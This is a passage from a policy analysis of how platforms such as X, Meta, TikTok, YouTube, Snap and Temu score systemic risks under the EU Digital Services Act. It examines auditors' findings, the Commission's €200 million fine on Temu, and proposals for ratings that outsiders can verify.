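| **X:** controls are "defined" | missing or unrepeatable procedures | X and its auditor |
| **Meta:** a risk level that depends partly on how many people were exposed | a count that doesn't fit the level | Meta, which keeps the counts private |
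| **Google:** a "much lower residual risk" | nothing definite, since neither level has a number | nobody |
| **TikTok:** "Medium" for all fundamental rights | nothing that TikTok has specified | nobody |

Ratings on X's probability scale are the easiest to show wrong. The lower levels say that a harm "may occur", so a month with few or no cases never disproves them, but frequent cases do. Outsiders can therefore show that a score is too low more easily than that it is too high, and in a safety rating, a score that is too low is the more useful error to catch.

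Even this scale doesn't define what counts as one occurrence. If a child lying about their age counts as an occurrence, X's score of 3 for the protection of minors was almost certainly wrong. If only a child coming to harm counts, an outsider would need evidence of the harm, which is much harder to get. X could defend the score by choosing the second reading after the fact.

The scale for the number of people affected is worse, because its lowest level, "negligible number", sounds like a headcount and its highest, "most users", sounds like a share. A harm that reached all of X's roughly one million EU users under 18 would affect a very large number of children but a tiny share of users. Scoring it 2 or 4 would be equally defensible, and the choice would change severity by 0.8 of a point.

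Nobody can directly measure how grave a harm is, but readers can compare scores, and they need no data to find it odd that X scored illegal goods above child sexual abuse material. Readers can make this criticism because X published its scores. TikTok gave all rights a single rating, so readers can't compare one right with another in the same way.

X's residual ratings are harder to contradict than the scores behind them. If a researcher had found far more hate speech on X in 2023 than expected, only the score for the number of people affected could have risen, because the probability score was already at its maximum and the control grade mainly reflects how well X organises its work. Most evidence of harm remaining on the service therefore cannot change the residual rating, even though the rating is meant to describe that harm.

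X also defined its ratings in words, so a rating can be shown to be wrong by those definitions. The low residual risk rating for child sexual abuse material in 2024 was correct according to the formula but wrong according to X's own definition of a low residual risk.

Many of the figures that platforms do publish are consistent with any risk rating. TikTok called its rate of proactive removals (those made before anyone complains) a sign that its moderation works. ECNL replied that removal figures show little unless readers know how much illegal content there was, how much TikTok missed and how many removals were mistakes. Chapman and Steinberg raised the same problem with Meta, which removed 4.6 million pieces of content from Facebook in early 2025 for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta found almost 96 percent of these itself. That percentage covers only what Meta removed,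 so it would be the same whether another 50,000 pieces had stayed up or another 50 million. If removals doubled the following year, that could mean better detection or more abuse.

### Do X's scorecards answer ECNL's complaint?

ECNL wrote that X had disclosed no thresholds or criteria for each risk tier in its 2024 report, so outsiders could not check the tiers.

Taken narrowly, the 2023 report answers this. X assigned the tiers by residual rating, and the 2023 report gives the range of scores for each rating. If the same ranges still applied in 2024, Tier 1 starts at a residual score of 15 and Tier 2 at 10. X (2025) wrote that the first year's method had "aimed to serve as a blueprint", which suggests that they did. Readers of the 2024 report need the 2023 report to work this out.

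ECNL's broader complaint was about the evidence behind each score, and the scorecards don't resolve it. The personal data scorecard has a 3 for the number of people affected. Readers can check X's arithmetic from there, but not whether 3 was the right score.

Checking the arithmetic in X's report is still useful. It showed that child sexual abuse material missed a high rating by half a point in 2023, and that the label "almost certain" conflicted with the probability of 4 given for elections. Outsiders could not have found such problems in Google's report. Reich and Calabrese called X's scoring method unclear, which seems too harsh given how much of the calculation X published. They had better grounds for noting that nothing indicated independent validation of the scores, and for doubting whether the scores reflected what was happening on the platform.

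X's 2023 report gave scores but little data to support them. The 2024 report has better data but fewer published numbers, so readers must reconstruct the scores. Outsiders could have checked far more if X had published the scores and the better data together.

X also did not say what evidence would change a score. In 2021, when the company was still Twitter, its researchers and several academics studied how its algorithm amplified political posts in seven countries. They found that mainstream right-wing parties benefited at least as much as left-wing ones, and often substantially more. According to the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, X cited this study in 2023 as evidence that the effects of recommender systems are hard to establish. That caution is fair for a single study, and X rated the election risk high anyway. But readers could not tell whether a second study would have raised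 the score by confirming the result or lowered it by contradicting it.

### What company documents from US lawsuits add

The best outside evidence comes from American courts. Hundreds of lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing products that harm minors, and the companies have had to hand over internal documents. In February 2026, Chapman and Steinberg compared the safeguards Meta and TikTok described in their 2025 EU risk reports with internal documents and expert reports from these cases. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, July 2026) did the same for Snap and YouTube, and also drew on sworn testimony.

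They found that few young people used several of the safeguards that the platforms had listed:

| Platform | Safeguard in the 2025 EU report | What the lawsuit documents contain |
|---|---|---|
| **TikTok** | screen-time tools | about 1.5 percent of users had turned on break reminders, and 0.7 to 1.8 percent sleep reminders (January 2024 to January 2025) |
| **Instagram** | parental supervision through its Family Center | 0.38 percent of young US users enrolled (March 2025) |
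| **Snapchat** | parental supervision, also called Family Center | less than 0.33 percent of teenage users enrolled (undated) |
| **YouTube** | break and bedtime reminders, on by default for under-18s | no measure of success; in a discussion of goals for 2025, staff wrote that they didn't know if the reminders "work" |

A tool that almost nobody uses cannot lower a risk by much, however well the company documents it. Snap mentioned its Family Center more than 40 times in its risk report without disclosing how many families used it. In an internal message, an employee described the initial goal as having "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to".

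High uptake doesn't prove that a tool works either. TikTok made its daily screen-time limit a default in 2023, and 77 to 91 percent of users had it. In TikTok's own experiments, its screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, according to an expert for the plaintiffs. Another internal table showed that the heaviest-using tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than four hours a day on TikTok. Managers had also limited how well the tools could work by accepting a fall of up to 5 percent in time spent, which is 12 minutes for someone who spends four hours a day on TikTok.

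Figures on the use of safeguards are only indirect evidence of residual risk. In its 2025 reports, Meta acknowledged that recommending accounts to follow could "connect bad actors to minors" and described tools for identifying suspicious adults. According to internal statistics from 2023 cited by the plaintiffs, Instagram had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors within three months. This figure is more direct evidence because it counts exposure with whatever safeguards Instagram had at the time, which is what a residual rating should describe.

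But the count doesn't prove that any of Meta's ratings was wrong. It predates the 2025 assessment by two years, and Meta may have fixed much of the problem since. More importantly, nobody outside Meta knows how many such recommendations a "medium" or "high" rating allows.

A single rating for all users may also be misleading. According to an internal Meta presentation, bullying, self-harm content and incitement to violence were each more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. A low rating that is accurate for adults might therefore understate the risk to teenagers, who most need protection.

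The documents have serious limits as evidence, most of which Chapman and Steinberg point out. Many concern only US users, some are undated, and others are older than the safeguards in the 2025 reports. The exhibit behind the Snapchat figure remains under seal. The material released so far largely supports the plaintiffs' arguments, and their lawyers have no reason to attach reassuring documents from the thousands a large company produces. The companies object that they have not yet had a full chance to present other evidence.

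The plaintiffs' selection of evidence affects the messages more than the enrolment figure for Instagram. An embarrassing message may reflect one employee's passing opinion. The enrolment figure is a total that Meta supplied, so the choice of messages could not have changed it, although the plaintiffs could still choose which tools to ask about.

The studies offer more convincing evidence that the platforms could have tested their own claims. TikTok and Meta tracked use by age and time of day, surveyed users about losing control of their time, and ran experiments on new features. Almost none of this appeared in their risk reports. Snap is partly an exception, because its head of user research testified that her team had never studied the effects on mental health. Snap may therefore have had little internal evidence on this subject to withhold, and so a poor basis for any well-being rating.

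The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders on YouTube for the first time. One in three of the videos YouTube then suggested contained harmful eating disorder content. The researchers also found that YouTube's panels with crisis resources appeared in only two of the 27 EU countries. A simulated user can't show how many real children have the same experience, but anyone can check whether the panels appear in a country where a platform relies on them as a safeguard.

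### Why YouTube's 51 percent is not an error rate

ECNL also compared the risk reports with the appeals figures in the platforms' transparency reports. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 of them, or 51 percent. TikTok received over 3 million complaints and restored about 1.3 million pieces of content, or 43 percent. Yet TikTok reported that its automated moderation was more than 98 percent accurate.

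These numbers can all be true at once, because users who think a platform has treated them unfairly are more likely to appeal, so appealed decisions are not a representative sample of all decisions. Suppose a platform makes 10 million decisions and gets 2 percent of them wrong, which is 200,000. If half of the wronged users and 1 percent of the others appeal, the platform receives 100,000 justified appeals and 98,000 unjustified ones. It will reverse just over half of the appealed decisions, although 98 percent of all its decisions were right.

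The true error rate could also be higher than this example suggests, since many people never appeal. Complaints about removals leave out harmful posts that the platform failed to remove. A reversal is also not necessarily an error. Instagram wrote that "not all restores are errors", though ECNL wanted to know what else they could be. ECNL applied the 51 percent only to appealed decisions, and noted that nobody knows how many of the appealed removals on TikTok were automatic. Its main criticism was that neither platform had discussed the high reversal rates in its risk report or considered what they meant for freedom of expression.

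X drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. Users appealed about 2 percent of its labels restricting a post's reach, and X reversed its decision in 1 percent of those appeals. It concluded that the labels were about 99 percent accurate. But if YouTube's appeals can't show that half of its decisions are wrong, X's appeals can't establish the 99 percent figure either.

The appeal figures show that mistakes are frequent in absolute terms. YouTube reversed nearly 1,400 decisions a day on average. If it had used X's probability scale and scored wrongful removals at "may occur within a month", this figure would have shown the score to be wrong. TikTok restored more than 7,000 pieces of content a day, but that neither supports nor contradicts its "Medium" rating for fundamental rights, because the rating isn't tied to any number.

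### How good are the platforms' replies?

Nobody told the platforms how to score risks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute noted that even the Commission's detailed rules for auditors contain no standard definitions, methods or datasets. *From First to Second Iteration* records that the European Board for Digital Services explicitly offered no guidance on compliance in its first overview of systemic risks. This is a good excuse for the lack of a common scale, but a weaker one for a platform that doesn't explain its own scale, because X published definitions, weights and scores without any guidance.

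Platforms also differ in what they do and who uses them, so EFF accepted that some flexibility is necessary, though it thought too much made the analysis unreliable. A search engine and a video app may well need different thresholds for a "high" risk to minors, but each could still publish the thresholds it uses.

According to the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, one of the two main reasons platforms gave for publishing so little data was that it may contain trade secrets or help people who want to abuse the service. The group accepted that platforms might have a case for withholding some details, such as the exact weights in a recommender system, but not totals such as the number of teenagers who use a parental control. YouTube's practice supports the group's view. Snap removed its figures on the prevalence of self-harm content from the public version of its 2025 report, but since 2021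 YouTube has published the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, and it would presumably have stopped if such figures were generally dangerous.

The other reason was that the Act does not explicitly require platforms to back up their claims with additional data. The coalition answered that users' trust is one of the Act's aims, citing recital 40, and that trust needs proof. This is a weak legal argument, since recitals create no duties, but a better argument about credibility. A company may be entitled to withhold the evidence, but then it can't expect readers to accept the rating.

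The most serious reply is that ratings require judgement. Reich and Calabrese agreed that not every risk or safeguard is easy to quantify. According to them, X argued that it is difficult to establish what causes an election result and that the effects of its algorithms vary with the context. Both points are reasonable, and a made-up number would be worse than an honest description. But if X cannot establish how much its service affects elections, it also cannot establish that the risk fell from high to medium between 2023 and 2024.

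## Have auditors or regulators rejected any of the scores?

Auditors and regulators can demand unpublished internal documents, so they could reject ratings that outsiders lack the evidence to reject. In their published findings on X, YouTube and the online marketplace Temu, they have criticised the basis for the scores but have not replaced any rating with another. X's first auditor saw no good reason for the drop from inherent to residual risk, and the Commission found that Temu had seriously underestimated how often its customers come across illegal products.

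### What EY checked at YouTube

Audit rules adopted by the European Commission (2024) require auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that they have not missed an error or omission. This is easier for some duties than for others. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) generally treated an error rate above 5 percent as a failure, alongside other serious shortcomings. A platform that had to answer 100 requests on time and answered 97 of them on time would pass. EY applied the same limit to the duty to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against systemic risks, for which a 5 percent error is hard to define.

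EY passed YouTube on its risk assessment but asked for better records. It wanted Google to explain, for each risk statement, how factors such as the recommender system and content moderation had affected the risk. In some cases EY had learned Google's reasoning only by asking managers further questions. It also wanted enough documentation to allow reperformance, which means repeating the work to see whether it gives the same result. This suggests that the files alone were not enough to reproduce Google's ratings.

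According to the audit, Google's internal manual for the assessment also sets a threshold for residual risk scores. When a score reaches the threshold, Google has to plan further measures, and EY confirmed that Google had identified measures for every risk above it. Critics had looked for such a threshold and could not find one, because Google left it out of its public risk report. The public still doesn't know what the threshold is or which risks reached it.

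EY gave a "positive" opinion on the new measures Google had planned after its first risk assessment, although it had not tested whether any of them worked. Google had not finished validating them by the end of the audit period in May 2024, so EY treated the question of whether they were reasonable, proportionate and effective as not applicable that year. It judged the planning instead, which was probably all it could do at that point. A reader who sees only "positive" next to Article 35 could easily think that an auditor had found YouTube's safeguards effective.

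EY also cautioned that risk assessment is "inherently judgmental" and that acceptable ways of measuring it can produce materially different results. By that reasoning, an auditor could accept either "medium" or "high" for the same risk. EY's opinion is good evidence that Google followed an orderly process, but weak evidence that any particular rating was right.

Albert reviewed all 19 first-round audits and found that the auditors had mostly checked procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a safeguard. In at least three audits, for example, the auditors recommended clearer rules on when a new feature requires an extra risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one. Doing so would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact".

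KPMG, which also audits platforms, noted in its *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* that some platforms had left their assessment of likelihood out of their risk reports. Article 34 mentions probability, yet X was the only platform to receive a negative conclusion on Article 34 or 35 in that round of audits. The auditors may have seen likelihood scores in the confidential versions of the reports, but if so, they did not treat the omission from the public versions as a breach.

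### FTI's objections to X's scores

The consulting firm FTI examined X's 2023 assessment. In its *Independent Audit*, dated August 2024, FTI reported that many of X's assessments showed little or no connection between the inherent risk, the controls and the residual risk. FTI wrote that X gave each risk a logical starting value and then reduced it "without any material logic to support the reduction".

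FTI's example was the sale of illegal products and services. X listed five risks and five controls but did not match any control to a particular risk. The controls amounted to contact with outside bodies, including law enforcement, and reports of past data. X did not estimate how much these controls would reduce the risk or say how much risk it would tolerate. It still halved the risk score, and described the remaining risk only as the possibility that bad actors would adapt and carry on.

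X's probability and severity scores for this harm multiply to 20, and its residual score is 10. The two numbers are on different scales, because X regrouped the 20 as a 5 before multiplying it by the control grade, so the drop from 20 to 10 does not mean the risk halved.

FTI's account doesn't quite fit X's rules either. FTI wrote that X had graded these controls "defined", which would give 5 × 3 = 15, a high residual risk. A score of 10 requires the better grade, "managed". Either FTI misread the grade, or the full version of X's assessment had a grade that did not match its score and FTI did not point this out. FTI was the auditor most critical of X's scores, but it seems not to have redone the multiplication. Its main objection still holds, because correct arithmetic would not have shown that the controls deserved their grade.

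FTI also concluded that X, which judged its controls mainly by user reports, could not confirm that the controls were reducing risk as expected. It added that, despite several discussions, X's staff did not seem to understand how effectiveness is measured or consider it relevant. FTI recommended ordinary steps, such as defining each control's purpose, choosing indicators, collecting data and testing the control against that purpose.

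FTI had limited evidence for some of this because it could not interview the experts it needed on controls and X had redacted some documents. KPMG observed that FTI's audit, unlike most of the others, did not follow the usual international standard for such audits, and that it was unclear which standard FTI had used to reach its conclusions. FTI did name standards from an association of information systems auditors. KPMG is a competitor, but its point is fair because different standards make FTI's conclusions harder to compare with those of other firms.

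Formally, FTI failed X for not showing how X's own systems affect the risks, not for scoring severity or probability wrongly. Severity and probability appear in the first paragraph of Article 34, and FTI rated X "positive with comments" on that paragraph. Its only complaint there was that X had finished the assessment late. It even called the assessment's approach and detail "logical", which is hard to reconcile with what it wrote about the reductions. FTI recorded its criticism of the scores under the second paragraph, which lists the factors a platform must consider, such as recommender systems and advertising.

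FTI came closest to contradicting a particular rating in its findings on children. X had rated the residual risk to minors "low" in 2023. FTI gave X a negative conclusion under Article 28, the separate duty to protect minors, and described a "high and inadequately controlled risk" that children would misstate their age and see inappropriate content. X had pointed to the small share of minors among its users, but FTI concluded that it could not confidently estimate how many there were because X relied on users to state their own age. The two assessments do not strictly conflict, since FTI did not mention the "low" rating in this finding or tie its "high" to a scale, but both concern the same children on the same service.

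### X's reply

X declined to make the changes. It wrote in its *Audit Implementation Report* that the Commission was already investigating its compliance with these duties, that the meaning of the law was uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. X said it would therefore wait for that decision. In the form's section on alternative measures, it entered "Not applicable".

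Albert considered this a weak excuse for disregarding the findings altogether. X's argument is somewhat persuasive for FTI's more debatable demands, such as a full risk assessment of every recommender system. It is much less so for the recommendation to measure whether controls work, because X needed those measurements for its own control grades and it is hard to imagine a Commission decision that would make them useless.

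FTI also asked X several times for the supporting documents that X had to keep for its risk assessments, but never received them. X replied that it stored all its risk assessments in a dedicated folder, but FTI had already seen the 2023 assessment and wanted the evidence behind it.

X's auditor, FTI, concluded in a report dated 27 August 2024 that X could not show what its controls achieved. The next day, X's board adopted the 2024 risk assessment, with better grades for the controls on hate speech, elections and child sexual abuse material. X must have prepared these grades earlier, and some of the controls may well have improved, but the timing makes the new ratings look worse.

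### No opinion during an investigation

FTI was unusual in reaching a conclusion about X. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued "disclaimers of opinion" on Articles 34 and 35, meaning they declined to reach a conclusion. The Commission had opened investigations into all four. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to do this in many such cases, because the Commission might have important evidence that they had not seen. Albert suspected that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. He cited the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act permits these disclaimers.

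The coalition's reason makes sense for a final verdict on whether a platform complied with the law, but is less convincing for the scores. An auditor can check whether a control grade fits the platform's own definition, or whether two scores produce the stated rating, without knowing anything about the Commission's files. The auditor could report these findings and still leave the legal conclusion open.

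The practice also removes the audit check on the ratings people dispute most. The Commission tends to investigate platforms whose risk management it doubts, and the auditor then says nothing about that risk management because it is under investigation. Since X was also waiting for the Commission, a slow investigation could delay any judgement on its scores for years. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, but X's risk management remained under investigation.

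### The 2025 audits

X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. Among the 19 platforms with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers August 2024 to June 2025 and differs from FTI's on every duty in this table:

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 34(1):** assess systemic risks, considering severity and probability | positive with comments | no conclusion |
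| **Article 34(2):** consider how recommender systems, moderation, advertising and other factors affect the risks | negative | no conclusion |
| **Article 34(3):** keep the supporting documents | no conclusion | positive |
| **Article 35(1):** take effective measures against the risks | negative | no conclusion |
| **Article 28(1):** protect minors | negative | positive |

BDO followed the coalition's advice and gave no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the three that matter most for the ratings. It therefore neither confirmed nor withdrew FTI's criticism of the scores. BDO also cautioned, in nearly the same words as EY, that risk assessment is inherently a matter of judgement.

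BDO did use X's risk assessment as evidence for its positive conclusion on the protection of minors, noting that X had assessed the risks to them in 2023 and described its safeguards. FTI had criticised that assessment, and it was already a year old when BDO's audit period began. BDO also checked, for example, that X removes users under 13 and does not show personalised advertising to those under 18. But the published audit contains no answer to FTI's point that children can enter a false age.

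An overall audit result does not show whether the auditor accepted a platform's risk scores. X's overall result was "negative" in both years, first because FTI found breaches and then because BDO, which found none, could not test the ten provisions under investigation. BDO wrote that without those provisions the result would have been "positive with comments", and X (2025) repeated this in its reply. A breach of any one duty makes the overall result negative, which is why YouTube's was negative for 2024 even though EY had passed its risk assessment.

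Google's reply to its second-round audit shows that the auditor still recommended improvements to both the assessment of risks and the factors that influence them (Google, 2025). Across the platforms, however, auditors' negative conclusions in that round were concentrated in content moderation rather than scoring (KPMG, *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, 2026).

KPMG could not include Temu because Temu had published no audit report by December 2025. The public therefore cannot tell whether an auditor would have objected to Temu's risk assessment, the only one that has since led to a fine.

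### The Commission's decision on Temu

On 28 May 2026, the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess its risks diligently. It set out three faults in the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026):

- Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service.
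- It had "seriously underestimated" how often people in the EU were likely to encounter illegal items.
- It had not properly assessed how its recommender system and its promotions through influencers could spread illegal products.

The Commission checked Temu's estimate through mystery shopping, in which an independent organisation bought products for the Commission without revealing who they were for. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed safety risks of medium to high severity, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission also used data from customs and national product safety authorities, which showed high rates of illegal products in the categories tested.

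The Commission rejected Temu's judgement about frequency, which is half of what goes into a risk rating, but its statement mentioned no score or label that Temu had given the risk. If Temu scored probability at all, the decision implies that the score was too low. The Commission did not say what the right score would have been or criticise any scale, matrix or formula, so other platforms cannot use the statement to work out how many unsafe chargers would make a risk high rather than medium.

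The Commission faulted Temu for a lack of specifics, but its own statement includes no percentages, number of products tested or explanation of how the testers chose the chargers. If they picked listings that already looked suspicious, the failure rate would be higher than for chargers on Temu in general. Customs officers may also concentrate on suspicious goods. The full decision may answer these questions. They matter less to the finding against Temu than they seem to, because Temu was supposed to know how common illegal products were on its own service, and the Commission noted that Temu had not even used existing public reports and tests.

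Illegal products are among the easiest systemic risks to check in this way. Anyone can buy a charger and have a laboratory test it, and EU law already defines when it is unsafe. A test purchase can't show whether TikTok's "Medium" rating for all fundamental rights is too low, or whether X was right to lower its rating for elections. The Temu decision is therefore a strong precedent for marketplaces but a much weaker one for the ratings that critics find hardest to verify.

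The Temu fine changes the incentives for all platforms, which until then mainly had reason to fear a high rating. The Commission fined Temu for the assessment itself and called the failure to carry out a proper one "a particularly serious infringement". A platform can now be fined for underestimating a risk, whatever it does about that risk. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises platforms that their assessments must rest on evidence and address their own service.

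### Temu's response and the findings of November 2026

Temu disagreed with the decision and said it was considering its options (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*). In a longer version of the statement, published by the news site Moedani, the company called the fine disproportionate. It also said the decision concerned its first assessment under the Act, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems.

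The objection about timing is partly right. All three faults the Commission listed concern the 2024 assessment, which Temu had to produce within months of its designation that May. But the Commission also drew on an interim assessment from 2025, and a later improvement would not make the 2024 estimate more accurate, though it could be a reason for a smaller fine.

Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan for correcting its risk assessment, and the Commission accepted the plan on 26 October. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that Temu promised stronger action on several violations. The plan calls for analysis specific to Temu's own platform and for reliable metrics. These requirements address the first two faults the Commission found, since a reliable figure for the share of illegal listings would make the risk harder to underestimate. Temu still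 decides which figure counts as high.

Three weeks later, the Commission turned from Temu's assessment to its safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (17 November 2026) described ineffective checks on whether products comply with the law, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. The Commission objected, among other things, that Temu's physical checks did not prioritise products the company itself had labelled high risk. These findings are preliminary, so Temu can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, the company could face a further fine, according to Euronews' *EU preliminarily finds Temu broke rules on illegal and unsafe products* (2026).

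The objection about physical checks takes Temu's "high" label as given and concerns what the company did about it. A regulator can raise this kind of objection without deciding whether the label was right, which makes it more practical than arguing over scores. But it also gives companies a reason to label fewer products high risk, since the regulator then has less to hold against them. The fine in May reduces that incentive, at least where the Commission can buy the products and test them.

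The November findings also concern what a platform would call control strength. The Commission asked whether Temu's checks, moderation and sanctions keep illegal products off the site. A marketplace whose controls are rated "defined" on X's scale could still fail that test.

### The cases involving Snap

Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, examined the levels Snap had assigned to risks on Snapchat and closed the case in January 2026. The Act is separate from the DSA, so the case has no legal effect on Snap's ratings in the EU. But it shows that a regulator can make a company's risk levels the subject of a case, rather than background to a dispute about safeguards.

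The Commission is investigating Snapchat under the DSA and has drawn on the company's risk reports from 2023 to 2025. It can compare what Snap wrote about the same risk each year and ask what had changed on the service. It can also read the self-harm content figures that Snap removed from the public version in 2025. Jahangir sees a similar interest in the proceedings against Meta, where regulators have examined how the company constructs and justifies its internal assessments, as well as the resulting harm.

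### The Board's yearly reports

The European Board for Digital Services published its first yearly report on systemic risks on 18 November 2025, according to *Report Article 35.2 DSA* (2025), a summary by the law firm ECIJA. The Board adopted its second and latest report on 1 July 2026. That report has a section on risk management as a safeguard for minors (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

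The Digital Services Committee's first annual report identified risks without rating them, which *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* criticised. In *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026), the Slovenian regulator AKOS described the second report as a "structured and evidence-based overview" of the risks that may arise from the platforms, so it too sounds more like a survey than a set of ratings.

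Much of the Board's material comes from the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* describes how the Board repeated what platforms had reported about covert foreign influence during elections, as well as X's observation that abuse and harassment lead some users to censor themselves. Collecting such statements is useful because a platform that omits a risk most of its competitors report will have to explain why. But repeating a company's description of a risk does not confirm the company's rating. Including a risk on the list also does not establish how serious it is on any one service, since a harm can recur on every platform and be minor on most.

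## What would a rating that outsiders can check look like?

An outsider can check a rating if the platform states what it measured, what it found, and which results would have led to a different rating. Platforms rarely include all three in their reports, but researchers have proposed several remedies, and the UK regulator Ofcom already ties its risk levels to written criteria.

### Measuring what users encounter

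Chapman and Steinberg want platforms to report results instead of listing safeguards. Useful figures would show how common a harm is and how much a safeguard changes that. Raw totals don't help much. TikTok reported in 2025 that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords, but Chapman and Steinberg objected that this number doesn't show whether the filter works. TikTok's 2026 report has a similar gap. According to Scott and Jahangir, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but it was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. If a random sample showed that nine in ten views of AI-generated videos were of labelled ones, readers would know how well the labelling works.

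For elections, Liberties and EPD list further figures that the platforms left out. They include amplification rates (how far the recommender system spreads a post), indicators of the variety of content users see, and counterfactual analysis, which estimates what would have happened without a safeguard.

Prevalence alone can't determine a rating. TSPA's *Implementing safety by design*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety staff, notes that the most common kinds of abuse, such as spam, are not the most severe. The limits therefore have to depend on the harm, because a share of views that is trivial for spam would be alarming for calls to violence.

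Platforms already set numerical limits for their own use. According to plaintiffs in the US lawsuits, Meta allowed changes to its ranking algorithm to worsen safety by up to 0.24 percent for teenagers but only 0.1 percent for users in general. It is hard to see why the limit should be looser for teenagers. Still, a company that can test its algorithm against such a figure could also test a risk rating against one.

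A platform has a reason to manipulate any figure that decides its rating. It could report less hate speech by defining the term narrowly, sampling in a quiet month or leaving out the languages it moderates badly. Fixing the definition in advance and having someone else draw the sample would help. The incentive would remain, but a control grade based on the platform's own description of its procedures is even easier to improve without making anyone safer.

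### Turning a broad risk into a testable one

A risk such as "negative effects on mental well-being" is too vague to measure. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes breaking such risks down into scenarios. Each scenario names the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. In one example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees far too much content about self-harm because the recommender system puts it in their timeline, and mental health crises among young adults increase.

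Auditors using this method first study the platform and decide who should take part, such as developers, lawyers and people affected by the harm. They then write the scenarios and choose the most important. For each one, they develop several possible measurements, from inspecting code to surveying users, and pick the best. Finally, they publish the results in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

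A claim about what the timeline shows to people in crisis is more useful than a "medium" rating for well-being because auditors can test whether it is true. They can also test the same scenario the next year or on another platform. Wider effects are much harder to test. Auditors could measure how much self-harm content the timeline contains, but they would probably need outside research to link it to a rise in crises.

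One systemic risk may need many scenarios, and a platform that chooses them alone could leave out inconvenient ones. This is a good reason to involve the people affected, who are likely to know which scenarios matter.

### Recording judgements about harms that resist counting

Better measurement won't settle every question. According to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, scientists still disagree about how common online disinformation is, whether it changes political views, and what fact-checking achieves.

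Fundamental rights pose a different problem. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between violating a right and interfering with it. Lawyers usually treat a violation as a yes-or-no question, but an interference can be anything from slight to serious. Hiding a holiday photo for an hour and banning a candidate for the last week of a campaign both interfere with freedom of expression, and a count of wrongful removals would treat them as equal.

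The proposed method is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The assessor picks one part of the platform, such as content moderation, and identifies who depends on it and who might be in a vulnerable position. The assessor then names the right at stake, decides whether the platform interferes with it, and asks whether the interference is justified. If it isn't, the assessor records how serious the interference is, how long it lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much it harms people's finances or well-being. The method also requires explicit thresholds for each category of risk and, where relevant, separate ones for users in vulnerable positions, so that a good average can't hide serious harm to a small group.

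With such a record, a critic of TikTok's "Medium" rating for all fundamental rights could agree that TikTok had identified the interference correctly but reject its reasons for considering it justified. The tree doesn't guarantee correct answers, and two careful assessors could still disagree. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues developed the design in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, but that doesn't show that two teams would rate the same platform alike.

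### Letting auditors draw the samples

For illegal content, *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors sample posts and analyse whether each one is legal. Auditors can estimate what moderation achieves by comparing a sample of what people try to post, taken before moderation, with a sample of what users can see afterwards. X's control grades lack this information.

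Outside researchers can do only part of this work. They can't see posts that a platform has removed, and X ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Auditors have better access, and the Commission's audit rules already require them to justify the size of any sample they use and how they chose it.

Sampling has limits even with full access. Reviewers disagree about what breaks the law, so no sample can be labelled with perfect reliability. Random samples also contain few examples of rare harms, so auditors need very large samples to measure those harms precisely.

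### Ofcom's written criteria

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services must assess 18 kinds of illegal content, from terrorism to animal cruelty. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) describes when each of four risk levels is appropriate and gives invented examples:

| Level | Typical grounds | Ofcom's example for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | a substantial amount of illegal content despite controls, or a severe impact even on a few people | a video platform with 10 million monthly UK users, where 0.01 percent of views are of hateful content |
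| **Medium** | a moderate amount of illegal content, or several risk factors and no proof that controls work | a game with over 500,000 monthly users and tens of incidents a month in voice chat |
| **Low** | no evidence of the harm and few risk factors, or controls that evidence shows to be very effective | a publisher's book club with 5,000 monthly users and a couple of reports over many years |
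| **Negligible** | the harm is impossible or extremely unlikely | none |

Ofcom asks providers to rate the service as it runs, with its safeguards in place, and expects them to choose the higher level when the evidence is inconclusive. But under X's rules, a well-documented control lowers the rating even if nobody has tested it.

X, whose measured share of hateful views was similarly low, rated the risk medium. Ofcom considers its hypothetical video platform high risk because even a tiny share of a huge number of views affects many people.

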